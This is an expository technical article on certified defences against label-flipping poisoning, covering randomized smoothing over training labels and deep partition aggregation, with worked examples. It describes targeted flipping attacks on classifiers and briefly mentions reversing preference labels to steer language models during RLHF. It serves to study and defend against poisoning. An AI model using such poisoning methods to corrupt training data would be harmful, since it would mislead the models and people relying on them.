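# Deep partition aggregation and randomized smoothing as certified defences against label-flipping attacks

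## What does a certificate against flipped labels guarantee?

In a label-flipping attack, someone changes some of the labels in a machine-learning system's training data but leaves the inputs untouched. The aim is to make the trained model err, often on one particular input. A certified defence gives each prediction a number and a proof that changing that many labels could not have changed the prediction. Most such proofs rest on one of two methods. Randomized smoothing predicts the class that the model would choose most often if the training labels were flipped at random. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains a model on each part and takes a vote among the models. Both methods give a guarantee of the same form.

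In supervised training, a learning algorithm fits a model to n examples, each consisting of an input (such as an image or an email) and a label that names its class. The model then assigns classes to new inputs. The labels often come from people or systems that the model's owner does not control. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) points to crowd-sourced annotation and to knowledge distillation, where one model's outputs serve as training labels for another. Spam filters learn from what users flag, so a spammer can report legitimate mail as spam and mark spam as harmless. Language models are vulnerable in the same way, because developers tune them on datasets in which people mark the better of two answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows how an attacker could steer a model by reversing some of those marks.

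### The attacker and the certified radius

The attacker in this literature is assumed to know the learning algorithm, the training data, and the test input to be misclassified. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) formalises this attacker as one who sees the test example before changing the labels of at most r training examples. The limit r is the only constraint on the attacker. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but a defence should not depend on its design staying secret.

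Write y for the list of n training labels and f(y, x) for the class that the algorithm, trained with labels y, predicts for a test input x. The training inputs never change, so the notation can leave them out. The prediction at x survives r flips if

f(y′, x) = f(y, x) for every list y′ that differs from y in at most r places.

The largest r for which this holds is the true robustness of the prediction. A certified radius is a value of r for which the condition has been proved. It may be much smaller than the true robustness, and Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, use the word "exact" only for certificates whose radius equals it. Checking the condition by brute force is infeasible, because there are more than 10^250 ways to flip exactly 100 of 13,007 two-class labels, and each would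 require retraining.

The defender does not need clean labels to use such a certificate. Suppose the defender has unknowingly trained on corrupted labels, and one prediction has a certified radius of 50. If the attacker changed at most 50 labels, training on the clean labels would have produced the same class, because they are within 50 flips of the corrupted ones. The defender still cannot tell whether anyone tampered with the data.

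The attacker may also choose a different set of flips for each test point, and Levine and Feizi (2020) state explicitly in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that the whole budget is available for each one. A real attacker must choose one corrupted training set, and the flips that change one prediction may not affect another. Figures that assume a separate attack on each test point therefore err towards overstating the harm from any single attack, as a guarantee should.

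Older guarantees concerned average accuracy. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied defenders who delete outliers and then fit a classifier, against an attacker who adds examples to the training set. It bounded the test error that any such attacker could cause, assuming that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to agree and that deleting outliers from clean data does little harm. For an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class, the bound was 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. Such bounds are useful to someone who runs a large service but of little use to a person whose loan application the model is judging, because an attacker could cause that one application to be misclassified while the average error stays within the bound. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping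 Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificates for individual predictions under data poisoning.

A certificate against flipped labels guarantees that the prediction would have been the same without the attack, but not that it is correct. Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, construct learners whose predictions are provably correct as long as the attacker has corrupted no more than a stated share of the data. Their main setting assumes that the true rule linking inputs to labels belongs to a class of functions fixed in advance, which nobody can check for photographs or film reviews. Guaranteeing only that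 the prediction is unchanged requires no such assumption, which is probably why the methods for neural networks offer only that guarantee.

Theory also sets some limits on how large a radius can be certified. Gao and colleagues consider a stronger attacker, who can replace whole examples. If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set, every problem that is learnable without an attacker stays learnable, with certificates. If the budget is a fixed share of the training set, the attacker can push the expected error towards 100% on some problems. This worst-case result does not rule out a certificate against flipping 1% of the labels in a particular dataset.

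### What a few flips do to an undefended model

Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked ordinary neural networks to see how vulnerable they were to flipped labels. They used MNIST 1 versus 7, which contains only the 1s and 7s from a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Dogfish, a small set of dog and fish photographs. For each test point, they ranked the training labels by how strongly a flip should affect that point, then flipped them in order and recorded how many flips it took to change the prediction. On MNIST they ranked the labels both by distance from the test point and by an estimate of each flip's effect on the loss there, and kept whichever attack needed fewer flips. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

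| Labels flipped | MNIST 1 versus 7 (13,007 labels) | Dogfish (1,800 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.03% | 93.67% |
| 10 | 98.15% | 29.33% |
| 25 | – | 0.50% |
| 100 | 91.63% | 0.00% |
| 500 | 46.74% | – |
| 1,000 | 15.03% | – |
| 2,000 | 0.65% | – |

With 500 flips, under 4% of the labels, the digit classifier's accuracy drops below 50%. The Dogfish classifier is far more fragile. More than 99% of its test points can be successfully attacked with 23 flips or fewer, about 1.3% of the labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their own attacks rudimentary and expect better ones to need fewer flips, so undefended models are less robust than the table suggests.

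Untargeted flips do much less harm than targeted ones. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% of the labels in the full ten-digit MNIST dataset lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 2.4 percentage points and that of a random forest by about half a point. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it. A model's average accuracy can hold up under scattered label errors even when an attacker can easily change its prediction on a chosen input.

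A model's confidence also does not show which predictions are fragile. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) searched for the smallest set of training labels whose reversal would change a given prediction of a logistic regression. The sets they found often contained under 2% of the training data, including for some high-confidence predictions. The abstract claims that so few flips can "always" change a prediction, but the results do not support this. After retraining, the prediction changed for 87% of test points on a hate-speech dataset but only about 40% on a set of graded essays. Where the search failed, a different set of flips could still have worked. A successful attack therefore gives only an upper bound on a prediction's robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

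High accuracy on clean data does not protect a classifier from poisoning. Gao and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network under targeted poisoning, and found that the more accurate methods, especially convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. They argue that a model flexible enough to fit its training data closely is also easier to mislead on one specific test point.

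Cleaning the labels before training may well remove most of the bad ones in practice, but it doesn't guarantee protection against any given number of flips. The procedure in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) compares each training point with its nearest neighbours and, if a large enough majority of them share a label, gives the point that label. This works when the attacker flips points deep inside the wrong class, where they stand out, but an attacker who knows the rule can flip other points. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) demonstrated the general problem with attacks designed to get past such filters. Testing a defence against known attacks can't show that it will withstand attacks nobody has tried.

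### Scoring a defence over a whole test set

A certified radius belongs to one prediction. To compare defences, researchers summarise the radii over a test set, most often by certified accuracy. The certified accuracy at r is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall as r grows. Take five test points:

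| Test point | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 40 |
| B | correct | 25 |
| C | correct | 10 |
| D | correct | 3 |
| E | wrong | 60 |

Certified accuracy is 80% up to r = 3, 60% up to r = 10, 40% up to r = 25, 20% up to r = 40 and zero beyond that. Point E has the largest radius but never counts, because its prediction is wrong.

Papers often summarize the curve with one number, the median certified robustness, but they define it differently. Levine and Feizi use the number of flips at which certified accuracy reaches 50%, so misclassified points count as failures. Three of the five points must therefore stay certified, which gives a median of 10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the number of flips up to which half of the correctly classified points stay certified. Only two of the four correctly classified points must then stay certified, so the same radii give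 a median of 25.

The two definitions give the same median when every prediction is correct, but the medians differ more as accuracy drops. At 90% accuracy, half of all test points is about 56% of the correctly classified ones, and at 60% accuracy it is about 83%. Below 50% accuracy, the median over all test points does not exist, and Levine and Feizi report none for an ensemble with 44.52% accuracy. Medians from the two papers are therefore not comparable without some correction for this difference.

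A classifier can also be robust without being accurate. One that ignores its training data and always predicts "7" has an infinite certified radius at every input, because no label flip can change its output. Balcan and colleagues use the same kind of example, a learner that always predicts "negative", to show that stability means little by itself. A constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 50% at every r on a balanced two-class task, and 10% on a balanced ten-class task. Rosenfeld and colleagues plot this accuracy as a reference line.

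On ten classes, the constant classifier has no median over all test points because its accuracy is far below one half, but its median over correctly classified points is infinite. A median over correctly classified points is therefore meaningful only alongside clean accuracy. On two balanced classes, the median over all test points also needs careful interpretation, because it marks where certified accuracy falls to 50%, the accuracy of a constant classifier.

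### Features learned without labels

A label-flipping attacker cannot change the inputs, so the attack cannot affect anything the defender computes from the inputs alone. Both methods therefore start with a network trained only on the inputs. RotNet, which Levine and Feizi use for MNIST, learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated. SimCLR, which both they and Rosenfeld and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes), learns to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same picture. Each network turns an image into a list of d numbers, its features, which are called label-free because they don't depend on any label the attacker could change. The defender then trains a small classifier on these features, and the flipped labels can affect only that classifier.

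Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested how the source of features affects the detection of flipped labels. They flipped labels in CIFAR-10 and ran the same nearest-neighbour check on two sets of features, scoring it by the chance that it ranks a flipped label as more suspicious than a clean one. For one pair of classes, the check scored 0.546, barely better than guessing, with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without those labels.

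Some experiments instead learn features from other labelled data. For MNIST 1 versus 7, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained their feature network on the other eight digits. For Dogfish, they trained it on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with the dogs and fish removed. The certificates then cover flips among the 1s and 7s, or among the dogs and fish, but not flips in the labels used to train the feature network.

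Clean features alone do not protect a model from flipped labels. In the attacks on MNIST and Dogfish above, the layers that compute the features were frozen, so the flips could change only the top layer of each network, yet accuracy still fell to almost zero.

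## How does randomized smoothing certify a prediction?

Researchers first used randomized smoothing to protect classifiers against altered inputs. The defender adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. A small change to the image shifts the vote only slightly, so a class with a large lead still wins. Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed that the proof doesn't depend on adding noise to an image or on the function being a trained classifier. They treated the whole process of training a model and classifying one test input as a single function of the training labels, the f(y, x) defined above, and added the noise to the labels.

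### A vote over every possible list of labels

For two classes, 0 and 1, randomized smoothing flips each of the n training labels independently with probability q, where q is between 0 and 1/2. It then trains a classifier on the noisy labels and uses it to classify the test input x. The smoothed prediction is the class that this procedure is more likely to output, and the vote share p is the probability of that class.

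Each of the 2^n possible label lists contributes to this vote. A list that differs from the actual labels in m places has weight q^m (1 − q)^(n − m), so lists close to the actual labels count most. Flipping r labels changes only these weights, not the class that a given list leads to, because the learning algorithm and the inputs stay the same. To certify a prediction, the defender must therefore know how much r flips can change the weights and how much change would overturn a lead of a given size.

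### From the vote share to a number of flips

Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. A label that the attacker leaves alone has the same noise distribution before and after the attack, so it contributes nothing. An attacked label keeps its original value with probability 1 − q before the attack and with probability q afterwards. Its contribution is

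Δ = (1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q),

with natural logarithms throughout. The noise is independent across labels, so the contributions add up, and r flips produce a divergence of rΔ.

The next step uses a general fact: reducing an outcome to a yes-or-no question can't increase the divergence. The question here is whether the model trained on the noisy labels predicts the original winner. The probability of "yes" is p before the attack and some p′ after it. The attack can succeed only if p′ is 1/2 or less. Among such values, the one closest to p in divergence is exactly 1/2, and the divergence there is

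½ log(1/(2p)) + ½ log(1/(2(1 − p))) = −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

If rΔ is smaller than this, the original class must still have more than half the vote. Solving for r gives the certificate:

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

The numerator and denominator are both negative, so the result is positive, and the defender rounds it down. The table shows some values.

| Noise rate | p = 0.99 | p = 1 − 10⁻⁶ |
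|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4 | 19 flips | 76 flips |
| q = 0.1 | 0 flips | 3 flips |

The radius grows only logarithmically as the losing share, 1 − p, shrinks. To certify each further flip, the losing share must shrink by about 15% at q = 0.4 and by a factor of about 34 at q = 0.1. To certify 100 flips, it must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at q = 0.4 and below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ at q = 0.1.

### A tighter bound for the same vote share

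The KL formula is convenient, but it usually gives a smaller radius than the vote share supports. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the largest radius provable from p, q and n alone. They studied changes to discrete inputs, such as black-and-white pixels, and Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the result to labels.

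Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by considering the most fragile function that has vote share p. Only the r attacked labels matter, because the attack doesn't change the distribution of the other noisy labels. The most fragile function predicts the winning class on exactly those noisy lists that agree with the original labels at the largest number of attacked positions, because the attack makes these lists rarer. If the winning class keeps more than half the vote under this function after the attack, it does so under every function with vote share p.

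Suppose one label is attacked and q = 0.1. Before the attack, the noisy label agrees with the original 90% of the time. If p is 94.4%, the fragile function predicts the winner in all of those cases and in 44% of the remaining 10%. After the attack, the noisy label agrees with the original only 10% of the time, so the winner's share falls to 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.9, almost exactly one half. Any vote share above 94.4% therefore certifies one flip, whereas the KL formula requires 99.3%.

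For larger r, the same reasoning gives sums of binomial probabilities. At q = 0.4, a vote share of 0.99 certifies 33 flips instead of the KL formula's 19, and a share of 1 − 10⁻⁶ certifies roughly 140 instead of 76. Rosenfeld and colleagues report a gain of about a factor of two at this noise rate. This is because, as the vote share p approaches 1, the tight radius approaches log(1/(1 − p))/Δ, while the KL formula has 2Δ in the denominator.

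The bound is tight in the sense that no stronger bound can be proved from the function's vote share alone. When Lee and colleagues checked every possible attack on a smoothed digit classifier, they found that 92.6% of test images were correctly classified and robust to two changed pixels, but the bound certified only 77.4%. They concluded that better certificates would have to use knowledge of the classifier itself.

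### Replacing random draws with a formula

Both bounds require p or a lower limit on it. The usual approach is to draw thousands of noisy copies and count votes, but here each draw would require training a new model, and the certificate would hold only with high probability. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling in their Algorithm 1 by restricting the model to one whose score is a weighted sum of the labels.

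The defender starts with fixed features, such as the label-free features described earlier, and fits a linear model to the 0/1 labels by ridge least squares. This method minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ on large coefficients. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per example, and h the features of the test input. The fitted score at the test input is then

α·y = α₁y₁ + … + αₙyₙ, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h.

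The model predicts class 1 if the score is at least 1/2. The weights α depend on the inputs and on λ. If λ is fixed, label noise doesn't change the weights, so retraining on a noisy list ỹ only requires computing α·ỹ. Rosenfeld points out that this alone would make it possible to sample with little computation.

The linear score also allows a direct bound on the vote. Suppose class 1 is ahead, and the defender wants to limit the probability that the noisy score falls to 1/2 or below. For any t > 0, the quantity exp(t(1/2 − α·ỹ)) is at least 1 whenever that happens and positive otherwise, so its average is at least as large as the probability. This is the Chernoff bound. Since the labels receive independent noise, the average is a product with one factor per label:

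- a label equal to 1 contributes q + (1 − q)exp(−tαᵢ);
- a label equal to 0 contributes (1 − q) + q exp(−tαᵢ).

Multiplying the product by exp(t/2) gives a valid bound for every t, so the algorithm minimizes the bound over t. The logarithm of the bound is convex in t, and Newton's method, which repeatedly moves to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation, quickly finds the best value, t*. If class 0 is ahead, t* is negative and the same expression bounds the probability of class 1.

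The algorithm sets p to the larger of 1 − B and 1/2, where B is the minimum, and substitutes p into the KL formula. It predicts class 1 if t* is at least zero and class 0 otherwise. No step involves randomness, so the certificate has no sampling error.

### A case with five labels

Suppose there are five training labels, all equal to 1, each with weight 0.2, and q = 0.1. The score is at least 1/2 when three or more of the noisy labels equal 1. The exact vote share is the probability of that event, 0.9914.

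The Chernoff expression is exp(t/2) × (0.1 + 0.9 exp(−0.2t))⁵. Its minimum is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, at t = 5 log 9 ≈ 10.99. Algorithm 1 therefore uses a vote share of 1 − 0.078 = 0.922, and the KL formula gives 0.36, which rounds down to zero flips.

The vote is more robust than that and withstands two flips. Class 1 still wins after the second, with a share of 0.775, and loses only after a third, which lowers its share to 0.225. With the exact vote share, the KL formula would give 0.96, which still rounds down to zero, but the tight bound would certify one flip.

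Rounding matters less with more labels. The table repeats the calculation for 101 labels, all equal to 1, each with weight 1/101.

| Method, at q = 0.1 | 5 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 (Chernoff share, KL formula) | 0 | 14 |
| Exact share, KL formula | 0 | 15 |
| Chernoff share, tight bound | 0 | 28 |
| True robustness of the vote | 2 | 50 |

In the larger case, the Chernoff step reduces the number of certified flips by one. The KL formula accounts for most of the other flips that a better black-box bound could recover. No method that uses only the vote share can certify the remaining 20 or so.

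### The class that the algorithm outputs

Algorithm 1 predicts the class from the sign of t* rather than by counting votes, and its prediction can differ from the majority vote that the proof is about.

The sign has a simple meaning. At t = 0 the logarithm of the Chernoff expression is zero, and its slope is 1/2 minus the average noisy score. The function is convex, so its minimum lies at a positive t exactly when the average noisy score exceeds 1/2. The algorithm therefore predicts class 1 when

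(1 − 2q) α·y + qA ≥ 1/2, where A = α₁ + … + αₙ.

This is an ordinary linear rule applied to the actual labels. It compares the average of the noisy scores with 1/2, whereas the majority vote depends on their median. The two disagree, for example, when four labels 0, 1, 1, 1 have weights 2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and q = 0.3. The average noisy score is 0.81, so the sign rule predicts class 1. But the heavy label stays at 0 in 70% of the draws, and the score is then at most 0.3, so the majority vote predicts class 0.

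Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the algorithm's output can differ from the majority vote only when the Chernoff bound is no better than 1/2, in which case the algorithm certifies zero flips. This resolves the problem for the labels the defender has, but a certificate also covers other label lists. Suppose a prediction has a certified radius of 10. After 10 flips the majority vote is still the same, but the Chernoff bound on the new labels may exceed 1/2, so the unchanged majority doesn't guarantee that the algorithm would output the majority class.

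With a fixed penalty, a separate argument closes this gap. For any function g of the noisy labels, the KL divergence between the noise after and before the attack is at least the average of g after the attack minus the logarithm of the average of exp(g) before it. Choose g = t*(1/2 − α·ỹ). If the attack brings the average noisy score down to 1/2 or below, the average of g after the attack is zero or more, and the logarithm is log B. The divergence rΔ must then be at least log(1/B). So the output of the sign rule can't change while

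r < log(1/B)/Δ.

This limit is more than twice the radius from the KL formula, which has 2Δ in the denominator and a smaller numerator. The radius Algorithm 1 reports is therefore valid for the class it outputs. In the example with 101 labels, the argument certifies 29 flips for the sign rule instead of 14.

### How much noise to add

At a fixed vote share, more noise always certifies more flips, because an attacked label is harder to tell apart from one that the noise has flipped. But more noise also lowers the vote share. The 101-label example shows the balance between the two effects:

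| Noise rate q | Chernoff bound on the losing share | Flips certified by Algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻¹²² | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 17 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻²³ | 14 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 5 |
| 0.45 | above 0.5 | 0 |

Low noise works best here, but it involves extremely small probabilities that need high-precision arithmetic. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that their smallest noise rates certified the most points on CIFAR-10 and Dogfish at all but the smallest radii. They suggest that the defender should add less noise when flipped labels can more easily mislead the original classifier.

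On MNIST 1 versus 7, the pattern was different. With q = 0.3, certified accuracy fell from 94% at one flip to 41% at 2,000. With q = 0.475, it fell only from 73% to 64% over the same range. Rosenfeld describes this as the usual trade-off in randomized smoothing, in which more noise lowers accuracy when there is no attack but makes certified accuracy decline more slowly.

The sign rule suggests a further reason. The amount by which the average noisy score exceeds 1/2 can be split into two parts:

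(1 − 2q)(α·y − A/2) + (A − 1)/2.

Noise shrinks the part that contains the labels, but neither noise nor an attacker can affect the other part, which doesn't contain them. At q = 0.475, the noise multiplies the label part by 0.05. If the weights for a test input add up to A = 0.9, the label-free part is −0.05, and even a score of 0.9 isn't enough for the algorithm to predict class 1. It then predicts class 0 almost regardless of the labels, and certifies a large radius for the same reason that a constant classifier is robust.

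The two parts separate cleanly only if A differs from 1, which it usually does because ridge regression tends to shrink the weights. Some of the large radii at high noise rates on MNIST 1 versus 7 therefore probably belong to predictions that make little use of the labels. The lower starting accuracy fits this explanation, since the noise rate can affect the sign rule only through this shift and the penalty. Comparing α·y with A/2 instead of 1/2 would remove the label-free part.

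### More than two classes

With K classes, the noise replaces a label with probability q by one of the other K − 1 classes, chosen uniformly. Rosenfeld and colleagues repeat the KL calculation and obtain

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log(q/((1 − q)(K − 1)))),

which is the earlier formula when K = 2. Here p must be above 1/2, so a class that leads with 40% of the vote gets no certificate from this formula.

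The same noise rate certifies far fewer flips with ten classes than with two. At q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the radius drops from 19 to 1. With ten classes, a label keeps its class 60% of the time and becomes each other class only 4.4% of the time, so the noise does little to hide a flip. The noise rate would have to be about q = 0.8 to hide a flip as well as q = 0.4 does with two classes.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues use smoothed linear classifiers in some of their CIFAR-10 experiments. They describe the method for K classes but print the two-class radius formula, which overstates the ten-class radius by a factor of about 2.2 at a noise rate of q = 0.1 and by less at lower rates. If their code uses the printed formula, the smoothing radii in those experiments are too large.

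To bound the votes, Algorithm 1 scores each class by summing the weights αᵢ of the training examples with that label. It then applies the Chernoff bound to the difference between the scores of each pair of classes. A training label contributes +αᵢ, −αᵢ or 0 to this difference, depending on its class after the noise. Newton's method again finds the best t. The algorithm finds each class's weakest bound against any rival and predicts the class whose weakest bound is strongest.

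The pairwise certificate guarantees that the predicted class still beats each rival in more than half of the noisy draws, but that class may not have the most votes. Suppose the scores rank three classes as A, C, B in 40% of the draws and as B, C, A in another 40%, and C comes first in the remaining 20%. C beats each rival in 60% of the draws but comes first least often. To certify the plurality vote, the defender can add up the bounds for all rivals and use the total as the losing share. With ten classes and q up to 0.4, this lowers the radius by less than one flip before rounding, so the distinction has little practical effect.

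The average-score argument also applies here, and the label-free part disappears. With noise, the average difference between two classes' scores is the noiseless difference multiplied by 1 − Kq/(K − 1). This factor is positive as long as each label is more likely to keep its class than to change to any other particular class. For a given penalty, the algorithm therefore predicts the same class as ridge regression without noise. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where raising q from 0.012 to 0.1 lowered certified accuracy at one flip only from 71.8% to 70.4%, but more than halved it at 300 flips.

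### A penalty computed from the labels

The proofs above assume that the weights α stay the same when labels change. Algorithm 1 takes the ridge penalty λ as an input, which is consistent with that assumption. In the experiments, however, Rosenfeld and colleagues set

λ = (1 + q) σ̂² d κ / (2n),

where d is the number of features and κ measures how unevenly the features vary. The remaining factor, σ̂², is the sum of squared residuals of an unpenalised least-squares fit, divided by n − d. The residuals are the differences between the labels and the fitted scores, so λ depends on the labels, and so do the weights.

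The certificate compares the votes of one fixed function under two noise distributions. If an attacker flips labels and the defender then recomputes λ, the function changes. The proof does not bound how much this change can affect the prediction, so the published radii do not strictly follow from it.

The error is probably small. If the fitted scores lie between 0 and 1, flipping 100 labels can raise the sum of squared residuals by at most 100. If the squared residuals averaged 0.04 on the 13,007 labels of MNIST 1 versus 7, their sum would be about 520, and the flips would raise λ by less than a fifth. This would mainly affect predictions close to the boundary. With smaller datasets or closer fits, the same number of flips could change λ much more.

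The simplest fix is to choose λ before seeing the labels, or to compute it from the inputs alone. Recomputing λ for each noisy label list would also restore the smoothing argument, because the choice of λ would then be part of the function being smoothed. But the score would no longer be a sum of the labels with fixed weights, so the Chernoff product would not apply and the defender would have to go back to sampling.

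### Attacking the smoothed classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how loose their certificates were by attacking their own classifier on MNIST 1 versus 7 and Dogfish. For each test point, they flipped training labels, starting with those whose flips pushed the score α·y furthest towards the wrong class. On MNIST 1 versus 7, accuracy under this attack stayed within 10 percentage points of the certified accuracy, and the gap narrowed as the noise rate fell.

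They argue that this attack is the best possible one against the majority vote, because flipping a label with a larger weight always lowers the winner's vote share at least as much as flipping one with a smaller weight. They were less sure about the classifier as computed, since some other set of flips might make the Chernoff bound unusually loose. With a fixed penalty, that concern does not apply to the predicted class, because the sign rule depends on the labels only through α·y. Flipping the most influential labels first is therefore the best attack on the sign rule as well. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this kind of greedy attack finds the smallest successful set of flips for any two-class score that is a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights. The number of flips the attack needs to cross the threshold, minus one, is therefore an exact certificate. For the rule that Algorithm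 1 actually uses, computing this certificate takes little more than sorting the labels by influence and requires no smoothing bound.

A 10-point gap in accuracy can also correspond to a large gap in the number of flips. At q = 0.45 on MNIST 1 versus 7, certified accuracy fell by only 10.5 points between 500 and 2,000 flips. When the curve is this flat, the certified number of flips can be several times too low even if certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to the Chernoff bound, but in the 101-label example that step loses one flip out of 50, and the KL formula loses far more. Mohgaonkar and colleagues argue more generally that certificates are overly conservative when they treat the trained models as black boxes.

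## How does deep partition aggregation certify a prediction?

Deep partition aggregation limits the influence of each label by giving it to exactly one of k models, which then vote on the test input. Flipping r labels can change at most r votes, so a class that leads by more than 2r votes still wins. The argument involves no probabilities and works for any kind of model, including neural networks, as long as training is repeatable. Randomized smoothing instead limits each label's influence by adding noise to all the labels.

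### From a training set to k votes

Levine and Feizi designed DPA for general poisoning, where the attacker may insert or remove whole training examples. The method has four steps:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. The remainder after dividing this number by k determines which of the k parts the example joins.
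3. The defender trains one model, called a base classifier, on each part.
4. Each base classifier votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. Every class has an index number, and a tie goes to the class with the smaller index.

The hash value of an example must depend on that example alone. If the defender instead assigned examples to parts in turn as they arrived, an attacker who inserted one example at the front would shift every later example into a different part, and all k models could change. With a hash, the inserted example joins one part and the other parts stay the same.

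The choice of hash function affects how evenly the examples spread over the parts, but the proof holds for any choice. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, report that the pixel sum has led some researchers to assume that attackers can easily aim poisoned images at a chosen model. They propose a sum with random weights, which is harder to manipulate and very unlikely to produce the same value for two different images. The certificate holds without this precaution because it already allows for the attacker's best case, in which every change affects a different model.

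In general poisoning, a label flip counts as two changes because the attacker removes the original example and inserts one with a new label. If the hash used the label, a flip could move the example to another part, changing both parts. The pixel sum doesn't depend on the label, so a flip changes only the part that contains the example.

### Sharing the inputs but dividing the labels

Semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), Levine and Feizi's version for label flips, relies on the attacker being unable to change the inputs. The defender sorts the inputs by pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assigns them to the k parts in turn, starting again after the last part. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST and k = 3,000, every part gets exactly 20 labels. This scheme can't be used against general poisoning, because an inserted image would shift the position of every image after it.

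SS-DPA also lets every base classifier learn from all the inputs, but only from the labels in its own part. Many semi-supervised methods mix labelled and unlabelled examples throughout training, so each of the k models would have to process the whole training set. Levine and Feizi avoid this by learning features from all the inputs once, without labels, and then training a small classifier on each part's labels.

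Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, generalize the rule that keeps changes contained. They divide the data into trusted data and data that the attacker may change. The part that a changeable item joins may depend on the trusted data, but not on any other changeable item. In SS-DPA, the inputs are trusted and the labels are changeable. A label's part and the features that all the models share depend only on the inputs, so a flipped label can affect the vote only through the one model that trains on it.

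Hashing would also satisfy this rule, so Levine and Feizi tested whether sorting worked better. On MNIST with k = 3,000, sorting gave a median certified robustness of 645 flips, compared with 606 for hashing. With k = 1,200, the medians were 485 and 460. The vote's accuracy barely changed, but the average accuracy of the individual models at k = 3,000 rose from 55.04% with hashing to 57.65% with sorting.

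They attribute the gain to the shape of learning curves. Hashing produces parts of unequal size, and compared with a model trained on 20 labels, one with 15 usually loses more accuracy than one with 25 gains. Equal parts therefore give the best average accuracy. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where sorting gave 392 flips against 387 for hashing at k = 1,000 and made no difference at k = 50 or 250. The number of labels per model doesn't fully explain this contrast. CIFAR-10 with k = 1,000 and MNIST with k = 1,200 both leave 50 labels per model, yet sorting raised the models' average accuracy by 0.48 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on MNIST.

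### Half the gap between the top two classes

Write v_c for the number of votes for class c on a given test input, and suppose that c wins. Levine and Feizi prove that the prediction survives

r = ⌊(v_c − max(v_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

label flips. The maximum runs over all rival classes c′, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The tie correction t_c′ is 1 if the rival has a smaller index than c, and 0 otherwise. A rival with a smaller index would win a tie, so c must stay at least one vote ahead of it.

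The proof follows a flip through the system:

- Flipping r labels leaves every example in its part, so at most r parts contain a changed label.
- Any other part has the same labels as before. Its base classifier is therefore the same model and casts the same vote.
- At most r votes change. The winner loses at most r votes and any rival gains at most r, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2r.
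- By the definition of r, the original gap to each rival was at least 2r plus the tie correction. After the attack, c is still level with or ahead of every rival with a larger index, and at least one vote ahead of every rival with a smaller index. It wins again.

The division by two accounts for the worst case, in which a model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up and so narrows the gap between them by two. A switch from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the runner-up, narrows the gap by only one.

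Suppose k = 1,000 and the votes are 600 for class 3, 220 for class 5 and 180 for class 1. Class 5 would lose a tie with class 3, so it counts as 220. Class 1 would win a tie, so it counts as 181. The larger of these is 220, and half of 600 − 220 is 190. After 190 switches from class 3 to class 5, both classes have 410 votes, and class 3 wins the tie. One more switch makes the count 409 to 411, and the prediction changes to class 5.

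If class 1 had the 220 votes and class 5 the 180, the strongest rival would count as having 221. The lead would then be 379, and half of that rounds down to 189. The certificate can't be 190, because 190 switches would again tie two classes at 410 votes, and this time class 1 would win the tie.

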